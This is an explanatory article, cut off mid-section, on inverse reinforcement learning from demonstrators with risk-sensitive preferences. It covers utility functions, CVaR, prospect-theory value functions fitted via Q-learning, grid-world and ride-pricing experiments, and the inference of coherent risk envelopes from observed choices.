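# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrators with risk-sensitive preferences

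## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about risk?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. An algorithm (the learner) observes the choices of a person or a machine (the demonstrator) and looks for goals that would make those choices sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), intending them to help machines acquire skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system is optimising. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest published application so far is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of the suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

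A driver who keeps avoiding a road that is usually fast but sometimes blocked may dislike something about the road, or may dislike not knowing when the trip will end. Most IRL methods can only infer a dislike of the road. They assume that the demonstrator is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to them, so they treat any caution in the behaviour as part of the demonstrator's goals.

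### Rewards, policies and returns

IRL usually represents the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states (such as a driver's location), actions (such as which road to take), transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and a numerical reward at each step. The return is the total reward over one episode. Many versions discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. A policy specifies the action the demonstrator takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Because transitions are random, the same policy can lead to many different returns, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over returns.

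Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and computes a policy with the highest expected return. IRL infers the reward from the policy, or from a sample of its actions, and the learner usually knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor too. The learner also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions given a reward. Most algorithms use one of three behavioural models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

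The simplest model has the demonstrator maximise expected return without error. People make mistakes, however, so many algorithms assume a Boltzmann policy instead:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The demonstrator picks almost at random when the positive number β is near zero, and almost always takes the best action when β is large. In the remaining model, maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping the policy random, which leads to a formula of the same form with a slightly different Q.

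In all of these, the reward enters only through an expected value. The noise in a Boltzmann policy is not an attitude to risk, though it can look like one, because it depends on the differences between actions' expected values and not on how widely each action's outcomes spread. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) introduced a method that accidentally took this spread into account, because it favoured randomness in the whole path, including randomness from the environment. Rawat and Rust point out that this creates a bias towards risk-seeking whenever transitions are random. The causal version, from 2010, counts only the randomness of the policy.

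### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Even if the demonstrator follows the assumed model perfectly, the learner cannot identify a single reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, have to exclude this degenerate case by extra means. The set of all rewards consistent with the observed behaviour is usually called the feasible set.

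A Boltzmann policy gives away more than an optimal one, since the ratio of two action probabilities reveals the difference between the two values of Q. Even so, Skalse and Abate prove that two kinds of change to the reward leave the policy exactly as it was, and that these are the only ones:

- *Potential shaping.* Pick any number h(s) for each state, add γ·h(s′) to the reward on arriving in the next state s′, and subtract h(s) on leaving s. Along any path the additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state that is the same for every policy.
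- *Redistribution over next states.* Keep the average reward of each action fixed, but move reward between the states to which the action may lead.

An action that yields a reward of 75 for certain has the same average reward as one that yields 150 or nothing on a fair coin flip. A risk-neutral learner can therefore swap one for the other without changing its predictions, but a demonstrator who dislikes uncertainty would prefer the certain 75.

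Under the Boltzmann model, every reward in the feasible set ranks policies in the same order, so the ambiguity doesn't matter if the learned reward is used in the environment where the data came from. But Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities change, even in only one state, a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly can be as far from the true one as their distance measure allows.

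### A sure 50 or a coin flip

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. If a fair coin decides the gamble, it pays €75 on average, so a demonstrator who takes the sure €50 is choosing the option with the lower average payoff.

The demonstrator may value each extra euro less than the one before. A utility function expresses this by assigning a value to each total. With the square root as utility, the sure 50 euros has a utility of √50 = 7.07 and the coin flip for 150 euros or nothing has an expected utility of ½·√150 = 6.12, so the demonstrator prefers the sure 50. Lazzati and Metelli model demonstrators as maximising the expected utility of the return. A utility function that flattens as the total grows makes the demonstrator risk-averse, one that steepens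 makes them risk-seeking, and a straight line makes them risk-neutral.

The demonstrator may instead value money linearly but weight outcomes differently from their stated probabilities. If an even chance of winning gets a weight of only 0.3, the flip is worth 0.3 × 150 = 45 to the demonstrator. A probability weighting function assigns such a weight to every stated probability.

The demonstrator may also care mainly about the bad cases. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. At level 0.7, the worst 70% of cases consist of the 50% in which the coin toss loses and another 20% in which it wins, and their average is (0.2 × 150)/0.7 = 42.9. At level 1, CVaR is the expected value, and as the level falls towards zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

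Since much of this literature works with costs (rewards with the sign reversed), the formal definition usually appears in that form. For an uncertain cost Z, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, write:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[max(Z − w, 0)]/α }

With costs of −150 and 0, the minimum lies at w = −150 and equals −42.9, as it should. Another common formula is shorter: the expected cost, given that the cost is at least its 1 − α quantile. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, give it only for continuous distributions. It fails for the coin flip because the quantile falls on the winning outcome and the formula cannot count only some of the winning cases, so it gives the plain average cost of −75.

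CVaR also equals the worst expected value over a set of altered probabilities (its risk envelope), a fact that Chow and colleagues use. In this set, no outcome's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. At level 0.7 the factor is 1.43, so the chance of winning may lie anywhere from 0.286 to 0.714. The worst case is 0.286, which again gives 0.286 × 150 = 42.9. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether the demonstrator focuses on the worst 70% of cases or distrusts the coin and assumes the least favourable odds in that range.

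Loss aversion is another candidate. If the demonstrator already regards the 50 as their own, the flip becomes a gain of 100 or a loss of 50. A demonstrator whose prospect value function counts losses more than twice as heavily as gains would also reject it.

The explanations all fit this choice but predict different choices in other situations. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the sure payment when their wallet is empty but to gamble when they hold €1,000. For both situations, the table gives the sure payment that each demonstrator would value exactly as much as the flip.

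| Demonstrator | Starting with nothing | With 1,000 already collected |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 75 | 75 |
| Square-root utility | 37.5 | 73.7 |
| Weight of 0.3 on winning | 45 | 45 |
| CVaR at level 0.7 | 42.9 | 42.9 |

Only the square-root demonstrator switches from the sure 50 to the gamble. For the others, adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises the value of both options by that sum, so it cannot change their choice.

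### What a risk-neutral learner does with the choice

If reward equals money, a risk-neutral learner predicts that the demonstrator will choose the coin flip, which pays 75 on average, over the sure 50. Boltzmann noise can account for an occasional choice of the sure 50. With β = 0.1, the model gives that choice a probability of about 8%. But the probability stays below one half for every positive β, so a demonstrator who takes the 50 most of the time contradicts the model at any assumed level of noise.

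The learner can then explain the choice only by changing the reward. It can infer that the prize of 150 is worth no more than 100 to this person, or that gambling carries a hidden penalty of at least 25. Either change reproduces the choice, but either can mispredict the next one. For example, if the learner values the prize at 90, which at even odds has the same effect as the weight of 0.3, it will predict that the same person would choose a guaranteed 100 over a guaranteed 150.

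The change is harmless in a single decision, where a learner whose reward for each amount is its square root copies the square-root demonstrator exactly. This stops working when the money arrives in instalments, because the learner adds up the square roots of the separate payments. Two payments of 75 would count as 17.3 and one payment of 150 as 12.2, although the demonstrator ends up with the same money either way.

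Skalse and Abate work out how much error of this kind the Boltzmann model can tolerate. When demonstrators take every action at least occasionally, a Boltzmann learner is guaranteed to recover the right optimal policies only if the action they take most often in each state has the highest expected return. The learner can therefore be wrong about β and still recover them. Someone who usually prefers the sure 50 violates the condition, and more data of the same kind will not correct the inference.

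### Why not simply use expected utility?

A natural remedy is to add a utility function to the model and change nothing else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theory has three parts: a utility function, a probability for every event, and the rule that an act is worth its expected utility. The square-root demonstrator is consistent with all three. The weight of 0.3 changes the probabilities, and CVaR replaces the expected utility rule.

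Economists and psychologists had reasons to look beyond the utility function. People have doubted since the middle of the twentieth century that expected utility theory describes how people choose, and experiments from the mid-1960s onwards added to those doubts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017). Maurice Allais gave a famous example in 1953. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, and under expected utility theory, removing a shared part cannot change the preference.

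Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 case concerns unstated odds. Singh and colleagues describe it with two urns of 100 balls, one holding 50 red and 50 black and the other an unknown mixture. When offered $10 for drawing red, people overwhelmingly choose the known urn, which suggests that they think red is rarer in the other. They choose the known urn again when offered $10 for black, which suggests the opposite. Both choices make sense if people consider a range of probabilities and value each urn by its worst case. Someone who thinks the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn could be anything from 0.286 to 0.714 would then value a draw from it at $2.86 whichever colour pays, against $5 for the known one. Changing the utilities of winning and losing can't explain both choices.

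Singh and colleagues also raise a problem identified by the economist Matthew Rabin, which is that under expected utility, even slight caution over moderate stakes implies absurd caution over large ones. They conclude that IRL needs a different class of models, especially for driving, where the odds are unclear and a collision can do great harm. Lazzati and Metelli still use expected utility, arguing that it has a well-known justification as a theory of rational choice and that a learner can estimate the utility function efficiently. The two groups disagree partly about what the model is for, since a model can describe a careful planner well and still fail to predict how people choose between Allais's gambles.

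### Three learning problems

Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three problems for models that contain both a reward and a risk attitude: learning the risk attitude when the reward is known, learning the reward when the risk attitude is known, and learning both. They state these problems for utility functions, but the same division applies to probability weights and CVaR.

The coin flip shows how the problems differ. Let V be the reward for the prize divided by the reward for the sure amount, let the reward for losing be zero, and let w be the weight the demonstrator gives to winning. If the demonstrator takes the sure amount, we learn only that w × V is at most 1.

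If we know the reward is money, V is 3, so w is at most one third. For a CVaR demonstrator, this means a level of 0.75 or lower. The observation narrows the risk attitude to a range, and choices at other stakes and odds would narrow it further. Lazzati and Metelli go on to solve this inference problem for utilities.

If the demonstrator's risk attitude is known, the same observation limits the reward. For a demonstrator who uses CVaR at level 0.7, w is 0.286, so the prize can be worth at most 3.5 times the sure amount, a range that includes its true value of 3. Standard IRL also treats the risk attitude as known, because it assumes risk neutrality. That assumption sets w to 0.5 and limits the prize to twice the sure amount, which excludes the true value.

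When both the reward and the risk attitude are unknown, a small prize with mild risk aversion explains the choice as well as a large prize with strong risk aversion. Lazzati and Metelli call this the most interesting and most challenging of the problems because it assumes the least. Singh and colleagues attempt both this problem and the version with a known cost. Whether the learner can separate reward from risk attitude depends on which other choices it observes.

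## How are loss aversion and a reference point inferred?

In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) study demonstrators who judge outcomes as gains and losses. They take the MDP and its rewards as given, so the learner only has to infer the demonstrator's risk attitude. They assume a formula for how the demonstrator values gains and losses, and the learner adjusts the formula's parameters until the predicted choices match the observed ones.

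### The prospect value function

The formula comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as a description of how people choose under risk. Its value function compares an outcome y with a reference point y₀:

v(y) = k₊ · (y − y₀)^ζ₊ for gains (y > y₀)

v(y) = −k₋ · (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ for losses (y ≤ y₀)

The parameters k₊ and k₋ determine how heavily gains and losses count, so a demonstrator with k₋ larger than k₊ is loss-averse. The exponents ζ₊ and ζ₋ set the curvature for gains and losses. When an exponent is below 1, each further euro counts less than the one before. This makes the demonstrator cautious about gains if ζ₊ is below 1, and willing to gamble to avoid a certain loss if ζ₋ is below 1. Exponents above 1 have the opposite effects. According to Ratliff and Mazumdar, experiments with one-off decisions typically find both exponents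 below 1.

### How the demonstrator values a gamble

The value function applies to single outcomes, so the model also needs a rule for valuing a gamble. Ratliff and Mazumdar define the value of an uncertain outcome Y as the number z that solves

E[v(Y − z)] = v₀

where v₀ is a constant called the acceptance level. In their experiments both v₀ and the reference point y₀ are zero. The value z is then the amount at which the gains and losses relative to z itself cancel out.

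Take the coin flip between 150 and 0 again, with k₊ = 1, k₋ = 2 and both exponents equal to 1. The rule becomes

½ · (150 − z) − ½ · 2 · z = 0

and the solution is z = 50, so this demonstrator is indifferent between the flip and a sure 50.

As with CVaR, adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises z, the gamble's worth to the demonstrator, by the same sum, so the model cannot represent someone who gambles only when they already have money. An outcome counts as a "loss" if it is below z, even if it leaves the demonstrator richer than before.

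Ratliff and Mazumdar also test an alternative with a single parameter, the entropic value function v(y) = exp(λy). With an acceptance level of 1, the same rule gives

z = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λY)]

The demonstrator is risk-averse when λ is negative and risk-seeking when it is positive. With λ = −0.0096, the coin flip is also worth 50 to the demonstrator. But the entropic function curves the same way for gains and losses, so it cannot represent someone who is cautious about gains but willing to gamble over losses.

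### From one gamble to a sequence of decisions

For sequences of decisions, Ratliff and Mazumdar assume that the demonstrator has learned what each action is worth through a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action and corrects it after each step. The correction depends on the temporal difference, which is the gap between what the step delivered and what the estimate promised:

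δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Ordinary Q-learning adds a small fraction α of δ to the estimate. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, pass δ through the value function first, and Ratliff and Mazumdar adopt their update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [v(δ) − v₀]

Suppose α is 0.1 and the estimate for the coin flip is 50. A win raises it by 0.1 × 100 = 10 and a loss lowers it by 0.1 × 2 × 50 = 10, so on average it doesn't change. If it started at the risk-neutral value of 75, a win would add 7.5 and a loss would subtract 15, so it would drift down. The drift stops when the average of v(δ) equals v₀. This is the valuation rule with r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) as the uncertain outcome, so the demonstrator applies the rule at each step rather than to the return as a whole.

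Shen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if the slope of v stays between two positive bounds. The prospect value function violates this condition at the reference point. With an exponent of ½ and k₊ = 1, its slope is 5 at a distance of 0.01 from the reference point and 50 at a distance of 0.0001. The slope grows without limit as the distance shrinks, so the function is not Lipschitz there. With an exponent above 1, the slope at the reference point is zero, which violates the lower bound.

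This causes practical trouble, because the safe size for α is at most one divided by the steepest slope. When the slope has no limit, the steps become too small to be useful. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore shift each half of the curve by a small constant ε, and call the result the ℓ-prospect function:

v(y) = k₊ · (y − y₀ + ε)^ζ₊ − k₊ · ε^ζ₊ for gains

v(y) = −k₋ · (y₀ − y + ε)^ζ₋ + k₋ · ε^ζ₋ for losses

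The subtracted terms make the function zero at the reference point. With ε = 0.01 and an exponent of ½, the slope on the gain side is at most 5k₊. As ε shrinks, the function approaches the original. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that Q-learning converges for the ℓ-prospect function whenever rewards are bounded.

### Fitting the parameters to observed choices

The learner can compute Q and the resulting Boltzmann policy for any candidate parameters. It then searches for the parameters that maximise the sum of the log probabilities of the observed actions.

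The search needs to know how Q changes when a parameter θ changes slightly. No explicit formula for Q exists, since Q is only defined as the point where the updates balance. Ratliff and Mazumdar show that its derivative φ solves a similar equation:

φ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + α · E[ ∂v/∂θ + v′(δ) · (γ · φ(s′, a*) − φ(s, a)) ]

Here a* is the best action in the next state. The first term inside the brackets is the parameter's direct effect on the value function, and the second is its indirect effect through Q. The learner starts with any φ, computes the right-hand side, substitutes the result for φ and repeats until φ stops changing. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that this converges to the true derivative, except at a set of parameter values so sparse that a random initial parameter value will almost surely miss it.

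The coin flip has no next state, so we can check the equation by hand for k₋. The direct effect of k₋ is −50 when the demonstrator loses and 0 when it wins, or −25 on average. The slope of v is 2 after a loss and 1 after a win, or 1.5 on average. The bracket is therefore zero when φ = −25/1.5 = −16.7. This predicts that raising k₋ from 2 to 2.1 will lower the value of the flip by about 1.7, and the value does fall from 50 to 48.4.

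The learner then uses the derivative to move all parameters a step in the direction that raises the likelihood, and repeats the process. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, so in the grid-world experiments Ratliff and Mazumdar run it from five random starting points and keep the best result.

### Tests in a grid world

The first tests use simulated demonstrators who move through a grid of squares. They can head in any of eight directions, and they move in the intended direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven with probability 0.01. One kind of final square gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1. Some of the remaining squares give −0.1 and the rest give 0.1.

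The learner is given these rewards and probabilities, along with the reference point and acceptance level (both zero), the discount factor (0.95) and the Boltzmann parameter β (4). It estimates only k₋, k₊, ζ₋ and ζ₊. The method could also fit the discount factor and β, but Ratliff and Mazumdar hold them fixed to isolate the effect of the value function.

Ratliff and Mazumdar chose parameters that lead to five different typical routes and drew 1,000 trajectories from each demonstrator. The learner used the same form of value function as the demonstrator. The table gives the average total variation distance between the true and learned policies. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. A distance of 0.015 means that the policies place 1.5% of their probability on different actions.

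| Demonstrator (k₋, k₊, ζ₋, ζ₊) | Error, prospect form | Error, ℓ-prospect form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 0.5, 1.5 (risk-seeking) | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 1, 1, 1.1, 0.9 (slightly risk-averse) | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 5, 1, 1.1, 0.8 (loss-averse) | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 5, 1, 1.5, 0.7 (loss-averse, more risk-averse) | 0.047 | 0.010 |

The learned policy reproduced the demonstrator's most likely route in every case. The smoothed form performed better throughout, which Ratliff and Mazumdar attribute to numerical problems at the reference point. Entropic demonstrators were even easier to learn from, with errors of at most 0.0022, because the learner had to find only one number. None of the five profiles has both exponents below 1, which is the usual pattern in experiments on people.

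That pattern does appear in the next test, where the learner may assume the wrong form of value function. The demonstrator has a prospect value function with k₋ = 2, k₊ = 1, ζ₋ = 0.9 and ζ₊ = 0.7, and the learner sees 10,000 samples of its behaviour. The prospect and ℓ-prospect forms both give an error of 0.015. The entropic form gives 0.054, probably because it cannot be concave for gains and convex for losses. All three still predict the right route. This is a fairly mild test of misspecification, because every candidate uses the same valuation rule and the learner still knows the reward.

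Ratliff and Mazumdar also varied the amount of data, up to 10,000 trajectories. The error fell roughly as 0.04 · n^(−0.54), where n is the number of trajectories, from about 0.003 with 100 trajectories to 0.0003 with 10,000. Their theoretical bound shrinks at nearly the same rate, n^(−0.5), and they conclude that the error comes mainly from the limited sample rather than from the search getting stuck. But the demonstrator in this test was entropic, so the search used the right formula and had only one parameter to find. A search over four parameters can fail in more ways.

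### Real prices, simulated passengers

In the second application, a passenger can take a ride at the current price or wait for a better one. Ratliff and Mazumdar built the MDP from Uber prices recorded in Washington, D.C. over two weeks in November 2016 and data on travel times. The price multiplier takes one of four levels from 1.0 to 2.2. At the lowest level, it has an 88% chance of staying there for the next three minutes. At the highest, it has a 55% chance of staying and a 9% chance of dropping straight to the lowest. Waiting carries a fixed penalty, the satisfaction from a ride declines over time, and a passenger who waits until the end must take the ride at whatever price applies.

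The passengers themselves are simulated, and the satisfaction they get from a ride is an assumed value. With prospect value functions, the errors ranged from 0.006 to 0.013 across three risk profiles. The learner can thus recover a policy when prices move as they do in reality, but the test includes no real person's choices. The direction of the effect of risk aversion is also unclear, because more risk-averse passengers are more likely to take the ride according to the main text, but less likely according to a figure caption.

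The journal version of the paper, by Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020), omits the ride-sharing application, the entropic comparison and the test with varying amounts of data. It keeps the grid world and the prospect and ℓ-prospect forms. Its theorem for Q-learning guarantees convergence with high probability, where the earlier version guaranteed it with probability one.

### Does a small policy error mean that the parameters are right?

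For the entropic demonstrators in the grid world, Ratliff and Mazumdar report that the learned value function matched the true one. For the prospect forms, they report only how close the policies were. There are good reasons not to treat close policies as equivalent to a matching value function.

When the acceptance level is zero, one of the four parameters is redundant. Doubling both k₊ and k₋ doubles E[v(Y − z)], so the z that solves E[v(Y − z)] = 0 stays the same. We can therefore infer the ratio k₋/k₊ from behaviour, but not k₊ and k₋ separately.

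A change in the exponents can also offset a change in this ratio. A demonstrator with both exponents at ½ and a ratio of 1.41 values the coin flip at 50, as does one with exponents of 1 and a ratio of 2. The next table compares these two with the earlier entropic demonstrator and shows which further choices would distinguish them.

| Demonstrator | 50% chance of 150 | 50% chance of 300 | 10% chance of 150 |
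|---|---|---|---|
| Exponents 1, k₋/k₊ = 2 | 50 | 100 | 7.9 |
| Exponents ½, k₋/k₊ = 1.41 | 50 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Entropic, λ = −0.0096 | 50 | 66.4 | 8.3 |

Doubling the prize separates the entropic demonstrator from the other two, but the learner needs to see choices at different odds to tell those two apart. In the grid world, the odds of a slip are always the same, although the amount at stake varies between squares. The policy error does not show whether this variation is enough.

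In an earlier conference paper, *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues fit three value functions to the same prospect demonstrator in a slightly different grid. A logarithmic function that imitates the prospect shape came closest to the demonstrator's policy, with an average error of 0.021 (measured as twice the total variation distance), compared with 0.026 for the correct prospect form. Yet the logarithmic function overstated the demonstrator's risk aversion and predicted the wrong route. The entropic form had a much larger error of 0.095 but predicted the right route. Choosing the function with the smallest average error would therefore have given the wrong formula and the wrong degree of risk aversion.

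Ratliff and Mazumdar also do not report how far a risk-neutral policy, computed from the same known reward, is from each demonstrator's policy, so their reported errors lack a natural point of comparison. With β = 4, an action worth 0.1 more than its only alternative gets a probability of only 60%, so policies with quite different values can look alike. Mazumdar and colleagues reasonably object to standard IRL as a benchmark because it learns a reward instead of a decision-making model, but that objection doesn't apply to a risk-neutral policy computed from the correct reward.

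### What happens with real people

The best evidence from people comes from the earlier study by Shen and colleagues, who fitted the same kind of Q-learning to the choices of 30 volunteers in an investment game. In each of 80 rounds, the volunteers chose three times how much to invest in a fictional stock, from 0 to 3 euros. The size of each investment affected which market they would face next. Consistently high investments led along the path with the best average return, which 17 volunteers mostly followed. Six mostly followed the most cautious path, which lost money on average, and the other seven had no clear preference.

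Shen and colleagues compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Applying the value function to the temporal difference lowered the score by 500 points relative to ordinary Q-learning, while applying a utility function to each reward, as in expected utility theory, lowered it by only 23. Unlike the values from ordinary Q-learning, those from the risk-sensitive model also correlated with the volunteers' brain activity while they were choosing.

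Most volunteers had both exponents below 1, which resembles the pattern in prospect theory, but these exponents are not directly comparable with those from a standard prospect-theory experiment. Here the exponents also affect how heavily probabilities are weighted, which they do not do in the original theory. In the table above, the demonstrator with exponents of ½ values a 10% chance of 150 at only 0.9, as if the chance were well under 1%. Shen and colleagues show that under this valuation rule, exponents must be above 1 to reproduce the overweighting of small chances that prospect theory describes for gains.

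Other researchers have applied IRL to human risk-taking without a prospect value function. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making* (2019) uses the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump can earn more money or burst the balloon. The study estimates how much weight players give to various features of the reward, so it again treats any caution as part of the reward.

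### Where do losses begin?

Ratliff and Mazumdar set the reference point y₀ to zero instead of inferring it, although it is central to prospect theory. They note that either the reference point or the acceptance level can be moved to zero without loss of generality. If the acceptance level is zero, raising y₀ by 10 lowers the value of every gamble and every sure payment by 10, which leaves their order unchanged. In a task of variable length, raising y₀ works like subtracting a constant from the reward at each step, and an observer could not tell the two apart.

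Setting both to zero at once is a stronger assumption, because it places the border between gains and losses exactly at the gamble's value. Suppose the demonstrator with k₋ = 2 and exponents of 1 has an acceptance level of 100 instead. The sure 50 then has a value of −50, since 50 − (−50) = 100. The flip has a value of −25, and because 150 and 0 are both above −25, both count as gains and loss aversion has no effect. This demonstrator prefers the flip by a margin of 25, just as a risk-neutral one would. A learner that assumes an acceptance level of zero would infer from this choice that the demonstrator has little or no loss aversion.

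In the journal version, Ratliff and Mazumdar list estimating the reference point and the acceptance level among the open questions. Nar, Ratliff and Sastry had already worked on estimating the reference point in *Learning prospect theory value function and reference point of a sequential decision maker* (2017). More recent applications of prospect theory often still fix the reference point in advance. For example, *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) sets it to zero when examining language models' choices.

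Economists have made more progress with one-off choices. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) point out that prospect theory does not specify the reference point. They define several rules that people might use to form one and estimate the probability that each participant follows each rule, keeping the rest of the model the same. An IRL learner could similarly compare a few candidate rules, such as current wealth or the expected outcome. It would need demonstrations in which these rules predict different choices. There are few of these in a grid world where all rewards are small and the demonstrator always starts from the same square.

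## How is aversion to bad outcomes inferred without a fixed formula?

Ratliff and Mazumdar's learner can only find risk attitudes that fit the formula it starts with. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues developed a method that needs no fixed formula in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*. They assume only that the demonstrator judges uncertain costs according to four general axioms, and the learner rules out risk attitudes that contradict the observed choices. Singh and colleagues extended the method and proved that its predictions converge. The guarantees are strongest for single decisions with a known cost.

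### Four axioms for judging an uncertain cost

The axioms come from finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed them as desirable properties of a risk measure and called measures with all four "coherent". In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) explain them by imagining an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit ρ(Z) to cover the robot's uncertain cost Z, which includes repairs and accidents.

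- *Monotonicity.* If Z is at most Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A robot that costs less whatever happens never needs a larger deposit.
- *Translation invariance.* For any fixed amount a, ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a. A certain extra charge raises the deposit by exactly that charge.
- *Positive homogeneity.* For any λ ≥ 0, ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z). Counting in cents instead of euros multiplies the deposit by 100.
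- *Subadditivity.* ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots together need no more than their two separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.

Expected cost, CVaR and the worst possible cost all satisfy these axioms. So does the valuation rule of the demonstrator from the previous section who counts losses twice as heavily as gains and has both exponents at 1. But *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) reports that valuation rules of this type are coherent only when the value function consists of two straight lines. The curved value functions that psychologists usually find in people therefore do not produce coherent rules.

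The axioms exclude other plausible demonstrators too. Someone who would pay to take either side of the same coin bet violates subadditivity, because the two sides cancel out. The entropic demonstrator violates positive homogeneity, because doubling the prize doesn't double the value of the coin flip. The people Lazzati and Metelli describe, who gamble only once they have €1,000, violate translation invariance.

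Positive homogeneity is the most contested of the four axioms. Föllmer and Weber object that under it, a risk that is acceptable stays acceptable at a million times the size. They prefer the broader class of convex risk measures, which drops this axiom but still never penalises diversification.

### The risk envelope

A theorem makes the axioms useful for inference. When there are finitely many outcomes, a risk measure is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set P of probability distributions such that

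ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

The set P is the risk envelope. A demonstrator with coherent risk preferences acts as if any of the odds in P could be the true ones, and judges each action by the odds in P that are worst for that action.

Such a rule obeys the axioms. For example, it is subadditive because the worst case for Z + Z′ must use the same distribution for both costs, while the separate worst cases may use different ones. Conversely, anyone who obeys the axioms behaves as if they were using such a set, however they actually think. Inferring a coherent risk attitude therefore means finding a set of distributions.

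If P contains only the true distribution, the demonstrator is risk-neutral. If P contains every possible distribution, it includes those that make a single outcome certain, so the demonstrator judges each action by its worst possible cost. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car controlled this way would never leave the garage, because it might crash. Most envelopes lie between these extremes. For a fair coin, the loss-averse demonstrator's envelope contains probabilities of winning from one third to two thirds. At the lower end, a prize of 150 is worth 50 to the demonstrator, as before.

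The learner needs to know the possible outcomes, how each action leads to a cost in each outcome, and (in the simplest version) the cost function. It doesn't need the true probabilities, because it infers the distributions in P directly. Singh and colleagues assume the demonstrator doesn't know the true probabilities either.

### What a single action reveals

Suppose a disturbance w will turn out to be 0 or 1. The demonstrator has to choose a number u in advance and pays a cost of (u − w)². If w = 1 has probability v, the expected cost is

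(1 − v) · u² + v · (1 − u)²

The expected cost is lowest at u = v, so a risk-neutral demonstrator chooses u equal to v, the probability that w = 1. A demonstrator who considers only the worst case chooses u = 0.5, which limits the cost to 0.25 either way.

We observe a demonstrator who plays u = 0.4. The learner looks for values of v that would make this action optimal. The derivative of the expected cost is 2(u − v), which is zero only at v = 0.4. It then calculates the expected cost of the chosen action under that probability: 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Finally, it rules out every v for which the chosen action would cost more than 0.24:

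(1 − v) · 0.16 + v · 0.36 ≤ 0.24

This simplifies to v ≤ 0.4, so no distribution in the envelope gives w = 1 a probability above 0.4.

With more outcomes and more control inputs, v becomes a list of probabilities, and several of these lists may make the action optimal. The learner picks the one with the highest expected cost. Both the expected cost and the optimality conditions are linear in v, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The maximum, τ′, defines a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) that must contain the envelope.

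To see why, let τ* be the demonstrator's worst-case expected cost at the chosen action. Since the action minimises the worst case, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints, imply that some mixture of the least favourable distributions in the envelope makes the action optimal. The expected cost under this mixture is τ*, and the mixture is one of the candidates in the linear program, so τ′ is at least τ*. Since τ* is the worst case, no distribution in the envelope gives a higher expected cost. The whole envelope therefore satisfies the learner's inequality.

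### What the action leaves hidden

We can't infer the lower end of the envelope from u = 0.4. For any u below 0.5, w = 1 is the worse outcome, so the demonstrator considers only the highest probability that the envelope allows for it. A demonstrator who is sure that the probability of w = 1 is 0.4 would play 0.4. So would one who thinks it could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, or from 0 to 0.4.

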